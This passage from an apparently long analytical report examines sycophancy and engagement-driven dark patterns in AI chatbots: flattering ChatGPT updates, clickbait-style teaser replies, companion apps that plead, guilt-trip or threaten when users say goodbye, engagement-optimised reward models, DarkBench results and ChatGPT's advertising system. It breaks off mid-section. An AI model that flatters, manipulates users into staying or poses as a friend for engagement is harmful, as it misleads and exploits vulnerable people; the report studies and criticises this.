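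HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of this harm. The Times collected cases without comparing ChatGPT's users with similar people who never used it, so its count doesn't establish how many would have become ill anyway. After introducing a safer model, OpenAI reported that 0.07% of users in a sample of conversations showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people at the time. That is an estimate of how many vulnerable people were using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Harm to one user in 1,400 barely affects an average, so an average A/B result can look excellent while a design does serious damage.

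OpenAI had some warning about its heaviest users. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three unnamed employees said some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI added the prompts months later, after reports of severe harm.

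### What happened when ChatGPT became less agreeable

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users disliked the change and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by making GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. OpenAI was now measuring flattery, which it had failed to do in April, though outsiders have to trust its definition of the term.

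In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal alert similar to Google's code yellow. Four unnamed employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told the Times he said that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time, OpenAI began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one.

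The effect on usage is harder to establish. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post by varunprajan, quotes Hill as writing that the safer chatbot came with "less usage", but gives no number. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from 500 million in April 2025 to 800 million by the autumn, and has since reached 1.2 billion. If making ChatGPT safer did reduce usage, people probably used it less often or for less time, or its audience grew less than the company had hoped. Such losses can matter a great deal to a company even while its audience is growing.

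### Do people return to a model that flatters them?

The best public evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which first measured how common flattery is. When 11 leading models were given requests for personal advice, they approved of what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

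Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how this affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable or unacceptable. The table compares how the two groups then answered questions on seven-point scales.

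| Measure | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again for such questions | +0.61 | +13% |

In the other two experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. The effects were in the same direction and mostly larger. A warm, chatty tone did not significantly change participants' judgement of the dispute, so a provider can't fix the problem by making the model sound more formal. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them rate it lower but did not protect them from its influence.

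The design probably exaggerates the commercial advantage of flattery. The comparison group talked with a model instructed to find their behaviour morally unacceptable, whereas an honest adviser would often say that both people had a point. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. The 13% difference is therefore between flattery and disapproval, and flattery's lead over tactful honesty may well be smaller. Participants also reported, after just one conversation, what they expected to do, and people don't always do what they expect.

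Unlike the experiments, OpenAI's A/B test recorded real behaviour over several days or more. The four employees' description of HH matches the experiments' result. OpenAI has the data to show how much flattery raises return visits but has not released it.

Cheng's study also helps explain why the A/B test and the public reaction to HH differed so much. Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the agreeable model as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter people. Evidently someone can know this in general and still take a particular compliment at face value. In the earlier inequality, q is then close to zero, and the provider loses almost no customers through flattery.

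HH raised q abruptly. It reached everyone within two days, and users could compare it with the ChatGPT they had talked to the week before. They shared its silliest replies, such as one saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. A participant in an A/B test sees only their own conversations and has no reason to suspect that the model would praise a stranger's terrible idea just as warmly. The critics may also have been unrepresentative. OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, but the A/B result suggests that many quieter users enjoyed it.

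### Replies that end with a teaser

In March 2026 users complained about a different way of prolonging conversations. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion on 7 March in which people shared ChatGPT replies that ended like clickbait headlines. One user had asked about the wolf cut, a layered haircut. ChatGPT answered, then added that stylists make "one very specific mistake" that can ruin it, without saying what the mistake was.

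An offer to continue is often useful, such as when a recipe ends by offering to adapt it for a vegetarian. The haircut teaser is different because it holds back something that belonged in the answer. Either the model could name the mistake and the user should not have had to ask again, or it was advertising information it didn't have. In both cases, the teaser draws another message from the user to prolong the conversation, which fits the definition of a dark pattern much better than a polite offer does.

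On 16 March OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". Its examples included "You'll never believe…" and the much more innocent "If you want…". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reported an improvement the next day.

OpenAI did not explain what caused the teasers. An update on 3 March aimed to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and other interruptions to the flow of conversation, and the complaints on Reddit came four days later. Training a model to avoid dead ends could plausibly teach it to end its replies with a hook, but the dates are the only evidence for that, and "dead ends" may have meant needless refusals. The model could also have picked up the habit from a reward for longer chats or by imitating clickbait on the web. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from screenshots which explanation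 is right, and no one has published a count of how often the teasers appeared.

### Sycophancy and engagement in the Model Spec

OpenAI has since added to its written rules, the Model Spec. It added a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025 and another called "Respect real-world ties" in October. The October section discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot, even if they treat ChatGPT as a companion. It has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers who build on the model can override it.

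The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec organises its rules around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents this as a way to help models judge situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the values, honesty, includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed both would tell the owner of the cereal café what was wrong with the plan, and would have no reason to hold back the haircut advice until the next message. The new version also drops most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions, including their treatment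 of sycophancy, and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully meet the new standard, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports. The April episode is a reason to take that admission seriously, because the Spec already discouraged sycophancy then. A written rule affects a model only if the reward signals reflect it and somebody tests for violations before release. The promises OpenAI made in the days after it withdrew HH therefore matter more than the wording of the Spec. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. The last policy would have stopped HH. OpenAI is not publicly known to have blocked a launch for this reason, so it is hard to know whether it would keep the promise when it conflicts with a growth target.

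OpenAI's 2026 release notes suggest it is still working on tone. A February update aimed for more measured replies, and one in May made GPT-5.5 Instant less long-winded. Shorter replies also save OpenAI money, so in this case its financial interests align with its users' interests.

### Accident, choice and correction

Flattery suits some requests. A person who wants encouragement before a marathon, and knows they are getting it, loses nothing. But someone who asks whether a business idea is sound wants an assessment, and praise that the model would give to almost any idea is useless to them. If the employees are right about return visits, HH was a dark pattern in the second case, because it brought people back with praise they would have rejected if they had understood it.

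The flattery began as an accident of measurement. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI set out to build a flattering model, as the maker of a companion app might. Releasing it was more of a choice, because managers had a warning and decided that the numbers outweighed it. Restoring GG was even more deliberate, since Altman acknowledged within days that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI seems to have accepted the flattery in exchange for better mathematics and coding. GG therefore shows how long a known fault can last when removing it means losing something else, but it is a poor example of manipulation for profit.

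OpenAI staff noticed the problem first but could not stop the release. Staff at Google in 2019 had also judged well but had no veto. After public complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update within two days. Complaints about the teasers had a similar effect, with OpenAI's update coming nine days after the Reddit discussion. Lawsuits came too late to affect HH. Raine's parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By November it faced five wrongful death suits. Its head of safety systems had already presented work on protecting vulnerable users in June, so the suits may have sped up that work but did not start it.

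Competition mostly pushed OpenAI toward a more agreeable model. Turley cited it as a reason to win back users whom the safer model had disappointed. TechRadar describes people who were still angry in March 2026 that OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, an overly agreeable model. They were threatening to leave, and their anger fed a campaign to cancel ChatGPT that had begun over a military contract.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy. The withdrawal of HH, which involved no regulator, is only weak evidence against this, because HH's flattery was so crude that people laughed at it. GG's milder flattery attracted far less ridicule, and GPT-4o remained the default until August.

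## Dark patterns found in companion apps and general assistants

ChatGPT became flattering even though most people use it for practical tasks. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell a relationship with a simulated friend, partner or fictional character, and longer conversations give the company more chances to show an advertisement or sell an upgrade. If the need for revenue produces manipulation, it should be more common in these apps than in general assistants. Researchers have found manipulative replies in both, but they have mostly tested the two in different ways.

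### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. In the Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. More than half of the longest conversations included one. Companies can use these goodbyes to detect when a user is about to leave a chatbot, which they can only guess at on a website.

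The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion. After a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", the researchers recorded the companion's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each reply was manipulative. The paper's abstract calls the goodbye messages "real farewells", but no real user sent them.

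| App | Manipulative replies | Carried advertising | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The paper's headline average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

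About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a human friend might. Others implied that the companion would suffer, pressed the user for an answer or hinted at something worth staying for. About one in eight described physically holding the user back. The mildest replies are dark patterns only if they keep people who would rather leave, so the researchers ran an experiment to test whether they do.

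### The teaser that kept people longest

In the experiment, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The chatbot randomly gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, attributed to a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

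| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user left without answering | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
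| Begs, and claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulation raised engagement by "up to 14" times. That figure is for messages sent after a reply that teased one more thing, and it is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost none. The same reply kept people about 80 seconds longer.

The teaser kept participants chatting because it made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening. Others were annoyed and wrote back to protest, which added messages but little time. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen,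 so it doesn't seem to need emotional attachment.

Begging and physical restraint raised the intention to quit by 24 and 28 points. The teaser didn't raise it, even though participants rated it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. In the earlier inequality, q (the share who notice) was above zero for the teaser, but s (the share of them who leave) was close to zero. A company that tracked cancellations as well as time spent would have good reason to remove the begging and keep the teaser. Users' anger protects them from crude manipulation, but it may also steer companies towards manipulation that users tolerate. ChatGPT's haircut teaser of March 2026 had the same form as the reply that worked best here.

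These experiments measured one goodbye among paid participants. They don't show whether keeping users for an extra minute and a half earns a company anything, or whether users who encounter the same trick every night for a month eventually delete the app.

### Chai's experiment with engagement as a reward

Chai Research, the company behind one of the six apps, tested on its own users whether longer conversations bring people back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot built on GPT-J, a small open-weight model. The company had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland.

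They then built a reward model, a second model that scores replies. It learned from 50 million partial conversations to predict whether a user would write back. It needed no human labels because the last replies before a conversation ended counted as failures. At each turn the chatbot produced four replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. In short A/B tests, this method made conversations about 50% longer without changing the chatbot itself.

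A 30-day test compared three versions of the reward model. All the figures are improvements over the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +24% | +12% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +4% | +25% |
| Both | +17% | +30% |

The version of Chai's chatbot that rewarded replies that kept people typing lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The version that rewarded replies users accepted without pressing the "retry" button barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. Combining the two rewards gave the highest retention, but its lead over the second version is within the margin of error, so Chai may have gained little by also rewarding replies that kept people typing.

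That is partly reassuring for anyone who hopes that profit and users' interests coincide, since a subscription business depends more on whether users are still there on day 30 than on how long they chat tonight. But a user can accept a reply because it is flattering, and OpenAI employees said that the flattering version of GPT-4o also raised return visits. Chai also had to pay to generate four replies for each one it showed, so it was already spending more on computing to make its chatbot more engaging.

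GPT-J is tiny by current standards, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Irvine and colleagues saw it as a first step towards training the chatbot directly on such scores, which is how large developers now use reward signals. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a later analysis of Microsoft's older chatbot Zo, also casts doubt on conversation length as a goal, because the users with the longest sessions came back for fewer of them. This is only a correlation, and it may reflect differences between people who prefer one long talk and those who drop in often.

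In the farewell study, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that sold something, even though it had published a method for maximising engagement. Its reward model may have learned that amusing replies retain users better than clingy ones, or the company may have changed its system by 2025. The testing method could also have affected the result, because the researchers reached Chai and Flourish, the two apps with the lowest rates, through developer interfaces, which may not behave exactly like the phone apps.

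### Paying for companionship

Companion apps put pressure on users through their interface design as well as their wording. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the screens of five widely used apps in November 2025: Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu. One researcher followed a script in each app, from sign-up to buying and cancelling a subscription, and two others reviewed the recordings. They noted 276 dark patterns, most of them designed to get users to pay or to come back.

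All five apps sell a virtual currency, which obscures what things cost in real money. Linky hands out its free daily coins on the subscription page, so users see the offer every day. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens. When the tester told Nomi's companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied "please don't go" and said it would miss them.

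The count depends on how many screens an app has and on what the annotators classified as a dark pattern. They disagreed most about techniques that look like ordinary sales, such as rewards for inviting friends. Still, the link with revenue is clearest here, because someone at the company had to decide to sell coins, whereas a language model might pick up pleading from the fiction it was trained on.

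### The 37 patterns in the CDT report

The broadest survey for general assistants is *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) started from published lists of dark patterns in websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to a chatbot, and worked out what each would look like there. They then looked for examples in press reports, existing products and replies to their own test prompts. Their taxonomy has 37 patterns in five groups and covers both assistants and companion apps.

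| Group | One of its patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | Implying that a chat is private | Meta AI promised to keep a secret, although company staff may read conversations |
| Misleading information | Making one choice easier than another | ChatGPT's reminder to take a break has a large black "keep chatting" button and a faint way out |
| Engagement | Turning use into a game | Replika rewards people for logging in every day for a week |
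| False emotional connection | Pretending to have a life | Kindroid set up social media accounts for its companions |
| Pressure to pay | Bait and switch | Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could see |

OpenAI introduced the break reminder to protect heavy users, but its layout favours staying, whether or not anyone intended that. A designer could fix this in minutes by giving both buttons the same size and colour.

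A taxonomy of dark patterns shows that a pattern can occur, and sometimes that it has, but not how often. Joshi and colleagues present their test prompts as illustrations, since the same prompt may get a different answer next time. One of the 37 patterns is targeting people when they are vulnerable, for instance with well-timed advertisements, but they had no evidence that any company was doing this. They also had not seen a chatbot company charge users to keep something they already had, such as a companion's memories.

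Some of the report's examples also stretch the term "dark pattern". In one, ChatGPT offered to help interpret a user's lab results and advised leaving out the name and ID number. The report classes this as "Safety Blackmail", a trick that extracts data from people under stress. It also counts asking for the size of a room before recommending furniture as a privacy trick. Most users would welcome both, so neither is a dark pattern in the sense used here unless the provider later uses the data in ways they would refuse. The taxonomy also includes invented facts, which are usually unintentional errors. The taxonomy works best as a checklist for designers and regulators, and the number 37 is a poor measure of how manipulative today's assistants are.

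### DarkBench and the differences between developers

Measuring frequency requires asking many models the same questions. *DarkBench* did this in 2025 with 660 prompts, written to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, which here means posing as the user's friend
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphization, or claiming to be a person or to have feelings
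- harmful generation, such as helping with a crime
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it

The researchers gave the prompts to 14 models from five developers. Three of those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then judged whether each reply showed the pattern, and human experts reviewed samples. The table gives the lowest and highest share of replies judged to show it among each developer's models.

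| Developer | All six categories | Posing as a friend | Brand bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (4 models) | 30–36% | 41–84% | 10–22% | 1–4% |
| Google (3) | 48–56% | 78–91% | 25–41% | 7–16% |
| OpenAI (4) | 48–61% | 65–95% | 31–64% | 9–26% |
| Mistral (2) | 56–59% | 65–93% | 1–8% | 23–32% |
| Meta (1) | 61% | 97% | 26% | 24% |

Models from the same developer scored alike overall, which the researchers suggest reflects each company's values and policies, though shared training data would have the same effect. The scores also can't establish the researchers' conclusion that developers explicitly designed some models to favour their own products, since a model may praise ChatGPT simply because the web text it was trained on was full of such praise.

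The overall average of 48% comes from prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, so it doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies are manipulative. Sneaking, which includes distorting a text while summarising it, was the most common fault at 79%, but a provider earns nothing from a distorted summary. The average also includes helping with a crime, which is dangerous but doesn't trick the user. A company might profit more from brand bias or from a model that poses as a friend. The judges were not entirely neutral, since Gemini rated brand bias in Google's models more leniently than the other two did.

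All 14 models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have published scores for their successors. Even a score for a named model can go out of date quickly. A March 2025 paper reported a 16% sycophancy rate for GPT-4o, a month before OpenAI released the version that it had to withdraw for flattery. The tests also left out the hidden instructions that providers add in their own apps, so the results describe the models more than the products people use.

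### Which patterns users notice

A benchmark can't show whether a reply would fool anyone. In interviews by Shi and colleagues, participants recognized some dark patterns far more often than others. Of the 34 participants, 31 objected when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with a list of products and prices. Only 19 saw anything manipulative in a padded answer, and only 17 in excessive flattery. One participant found it "heart-warming" when the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication.

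These counts may be too high, because the interviewers asked about manipulation after every pair of replies, which would make people suspicious. All the participants were under 30 and used chatbots regularly, and many studied computing. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at spotting the patterns. The product list was also easy to notice because nobody had asked for it. A single paid mention inside a useful answer could be much harder to spot.

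An assistant's provider can therefore use flattery and padding more easily than pleading, which would look bizarre from a program just asked to fix a spreadsheet.

### Does the way a company earns predict the patterns?

The farewell study is the nearest thing to a direct test, but the evidence it provides is weak. Manipulative replies averaged 43% in the three apps with advertising and 29% in the two that sold extras without advertising, as one would expect if advertising makes longer conversations more valuable. But there are only five apps, and Chai had the lowest rate of the five despite carrying advertising. Each extra message from a Replika subscriber on a flat fee costs the company money, yet its companions resisted almost a third of goodbyes. The pleas may help form a habit that keeps people subscribed, or they may just be what a model writes when it plays a devoted partner.

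De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish as a sign that manipulative design is not inevitable, and it does show that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish differed from the other apps in almost every respect that could matter, including its purpose, its legal form and the fact that it sold its users nothing, so its behavior can't be attributed to any one of them. It also doesn't show whether an app that behaves this way can pay for itself.

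DarkBench gives the revenue explanation even less support. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, posed as a friend in 93% of the relevant replies, although Mistral earns nothing when someone chats with a downloaded copy. Anthropic's four models ranged from 41% to 84% on the same measure, although the company earned money the same way throughout. Differences in training must explain much of this.

The role a chatbot plays may matter more than who pays for it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom shared parts of their chats. Six had chosen a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. When one told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. DeepSeek's chatbot assured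 a woman that it truly existed. These replies closely resemble those of companion apps, although the products were built mainly for other purposes.

The worst case in the study came from Character.AI, where a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill man in a book. The threat could have come from that description rather than from any attempt by the company to keep her using the app. The same problem affects the farewell study, which sampled popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, because such a sample will include many jealous boyfriends if users like them.

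Chen and Hiniker looked for people in such relationships, so their interviews can't show how often assistants behave this way. But the interviews do show that a law covering only apps sold as companions would miss some of the same conduct.

Role and revenue are hard to separate because companies choose which roles to offer, and they offer romantic ones partly because people pay for them. One participant paid $40 for a companion and thought the money well spent because it helped his mental health. A company can therefore profit from manipulative replies without rewarding them in training, by selling a character that tends to produce them and not correcting it.

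A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left general assistants out of their audit. Someone could send the same 200 goodbyes to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first as they normally behave and then after asking them to play a partner. If the pleading appeared only in the second set, the role would be the main cause. Repeating the test on free accounts with advertising and paid accounts without it would show how much the source of income adds.

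## Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort" for the company, according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). Two years later, OpenAI was selling ads in 89 countries. ChatGPT is therefore a real-world test of what happens when a general assistant's provider starts to earn money from advertisers.

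### From last resort to 89 countries

Money is the obvious explanation for the reversal. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cites Altman's remarks alongside internal documents, obtained by The Information, that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a more idealistic reason at Davos in January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026) quotes her as saying that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, not just "humanity who can pay". The two reasons are compatible, since ads earn money from people who would never subscribe.

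In December 2025, before ads launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI declared a "code red", an internal emergency that put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026), news reports that month suggested that OpenAI's models might give sponsored products priority inside answers. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, rejected that idea on 16 January 2026 when she announced the advertising plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026).

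OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. It then expanded the tests to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026)). Later that month it added 31 European countries (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026)). It had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Many of the new advertisers were probably small firms, because in May OpenAI had opened a website where businesses could buy ads themselves and dropped its $50,000 minimum spend.

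### A few dollars per user

EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reports that the pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue in the spring. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gave an annualized run rate of $1 billion on 31 August. Friar said in early December that the rate was $2 billion before the holidays and rose to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether that pace will last, since shops spend unusually heavily on those days. January's figure will be a better guide to whether it does.

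Spread across 1.2 billion weekly users, $3 billion is $2.50 per user per year, or about 21 cents a month. The August rate was about a dollar per user per year. These averages include subscribers and teenagers who see no ads, so each user who does see ads brings in somewhat more.

Coinlive's *OpenAI launches advertising platform* puts Google's advertising revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $77.25 billion. Coinlive attributes all of it to search, but the figure may include Google's other ads. At that rate, Google earns ChatGPT's $3 billion in three and a half days. Even if everyone on Earth used Google, it would earn about $37 per person a year, roughly fifteen times what ChatGPT earns per user.

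OpenAI hopes to close much of that gap. It reportedly aimed for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI launches Ads Manager for ChatGPT* (2026), a short summary of an *Inc.* magazine story. It will almost certainly miss the first target if that meant revenue over the year. Even if ads had earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from launch through August, $2 billion from September through November and $3 billion in December, the total would be only about $1.3 billion. The true figure must be lower because revenue started from nothing. The 2030 target would require $83 from each of today's users. Google's advertising staff were under pressure over a much smaller shortfall when they declared their code yellow in 2019.

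Some ways of earning more are harmless to users. OpenAI can enter more countries or attract more bidders, which raises ad prices. It can also show more ads or get people to click on more of them, both of which affect the product directly. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* is based on 401,000 prompts run in May and June. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in August SE Ranking, a search marketing company, found ads on 25–30% of commercial queries in a preliminary American study of 50,000 prompts. The two firms used different prompts, so the numbers don't establish that ads became more common over the summer.

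OpenAI currently seems to have more ad space in ChatGPT than advertisers to fill it. In November it signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. An extra message is worth little to a provider that can't sell the space beneath it, so OpenAI will have a stronger motive to prolong conversations if demand from advertisers catches up.

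### How the system chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the design. Suppose someone asks for a dinner menu for eight guests. While one system writes the menu, another turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find ads on similar subjects. A language model with extra training for the task then interprets the conversation and proposes candidate ads, perhaps for a grocery delivery service and a credit card with restaurant rewards.

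Software checks whether each candidate ad is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Other filters enforce the advertisers' targeting and budgets, apply OpenAI's policies and remove duplicates. An auction then sets placement and price. A final check can block an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning ad appears below the menu with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

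Advertisers write a "context hint" of up to 280 characters describing the conversations that suit their product, rather than buying keywords (*LLM Ads Explained*, 2026), and set a maximum bid. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click. It describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", so relevance counts alongside money and the winner pays only enough to beat the runner-up.

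OpenAI's help page doesn't give the formula, but the textbook version multiplies each bid by a relevance score. In an invented example, a grocer who bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 gets 2.4, and a bank that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3 gets 1.5. The grocer wins and pays about $1.88, the bid it would have needed to match the bank's 1.5. The weighting protects users to some extent, since an advertiser with little to offer them has to pay far more to appear.

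OpenAI has also changed what it charges for. At first, advertisers paid each time an ad appeared. OpenAI added cost-per-click bidding in May (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026)), and by the end of August most campaigns used it or let OpenAI optimize for results such as purchases. Advertisers who pay by the click no longer pay for ads that everyone ignores. But OpenAI earns nothing from those ads, so it has the same reason Google had to make ads look more like the content around them.

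A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI would gain less from prolonging every conversation than from steering conversations towards things people can buy. If one viewer in a hundred clicks, an invented rate, an ad at $3 a click earns an average of three cents each time it appears. An ad below a reply about running shoes would easily cover the one cent of computing assumed earlier. A reply about a child's homework, with no ad below it, would lose one cent.

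Advertisers receive total views, clicks, spending and purchases, but not conversations. To count purchases, they can add a "pixel" to their websites, a piece of code that sends OpenAI data on what visitors do there. OpenAI uses this data to choose ads as well as to measure their results.

A click on an ad can still reveal something about a conversation. OpenAI lets advertisers attach tracking tags to their links and write a different context hint for each group of ads. A travel company could write one hint for honeymoons and another for trips after a divorce, and give each group its own tag. It could then make a fair guess about which kind of trip a visitor had discussed with ChatGPT, though it couldn't be sure, because hints only guide how ads are matched to conversations. People who read that their chats stay private may not expect advertisers to learn even this much.

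### Who sees ads, and the price of refusing them

ChatGPT shows ads to logged-in adults on the free plan and the Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. The Plus, Pro, business and education plans have no ads. OpenAI also doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whose activity suggests they are.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages per day. OpenAI describes this choice only for the free plan, so someone already paying for Go would apparently have to upgrade to Plus to avoid ads.

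The trade is not a dark pattern in itself. OpenAI announced it openly, and a user who understands it could reasonably prefer either side. It also has an economic reason, because a free user without ads costs money and brings in none. But the details could change that judgement. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote "fewer" messages without giving a number, and users can't weigh the trade without knowing how many messages they would give up. A tiny allowance, a hidden setting or a reminder to turn ads back on whenever the messages ran out would make the choice much less genuine.

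Personalization raises more doubt. Users can stop OpenAI from using their past chats for ads, and the company doesn't say that they get fewer messages if they do. But in countries where the setting is on by default, they have to find it and turn it off. Many will probably leave it on, as people do with pre-ticked boxes. If ChatGPT asked users on the first day whether they wanted personalized ads, with two equally prominent buttons, the share who chose them would settle whether this default is a dark pattern.

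### Five principles and what has changed

Simo's announcement set out five principles:

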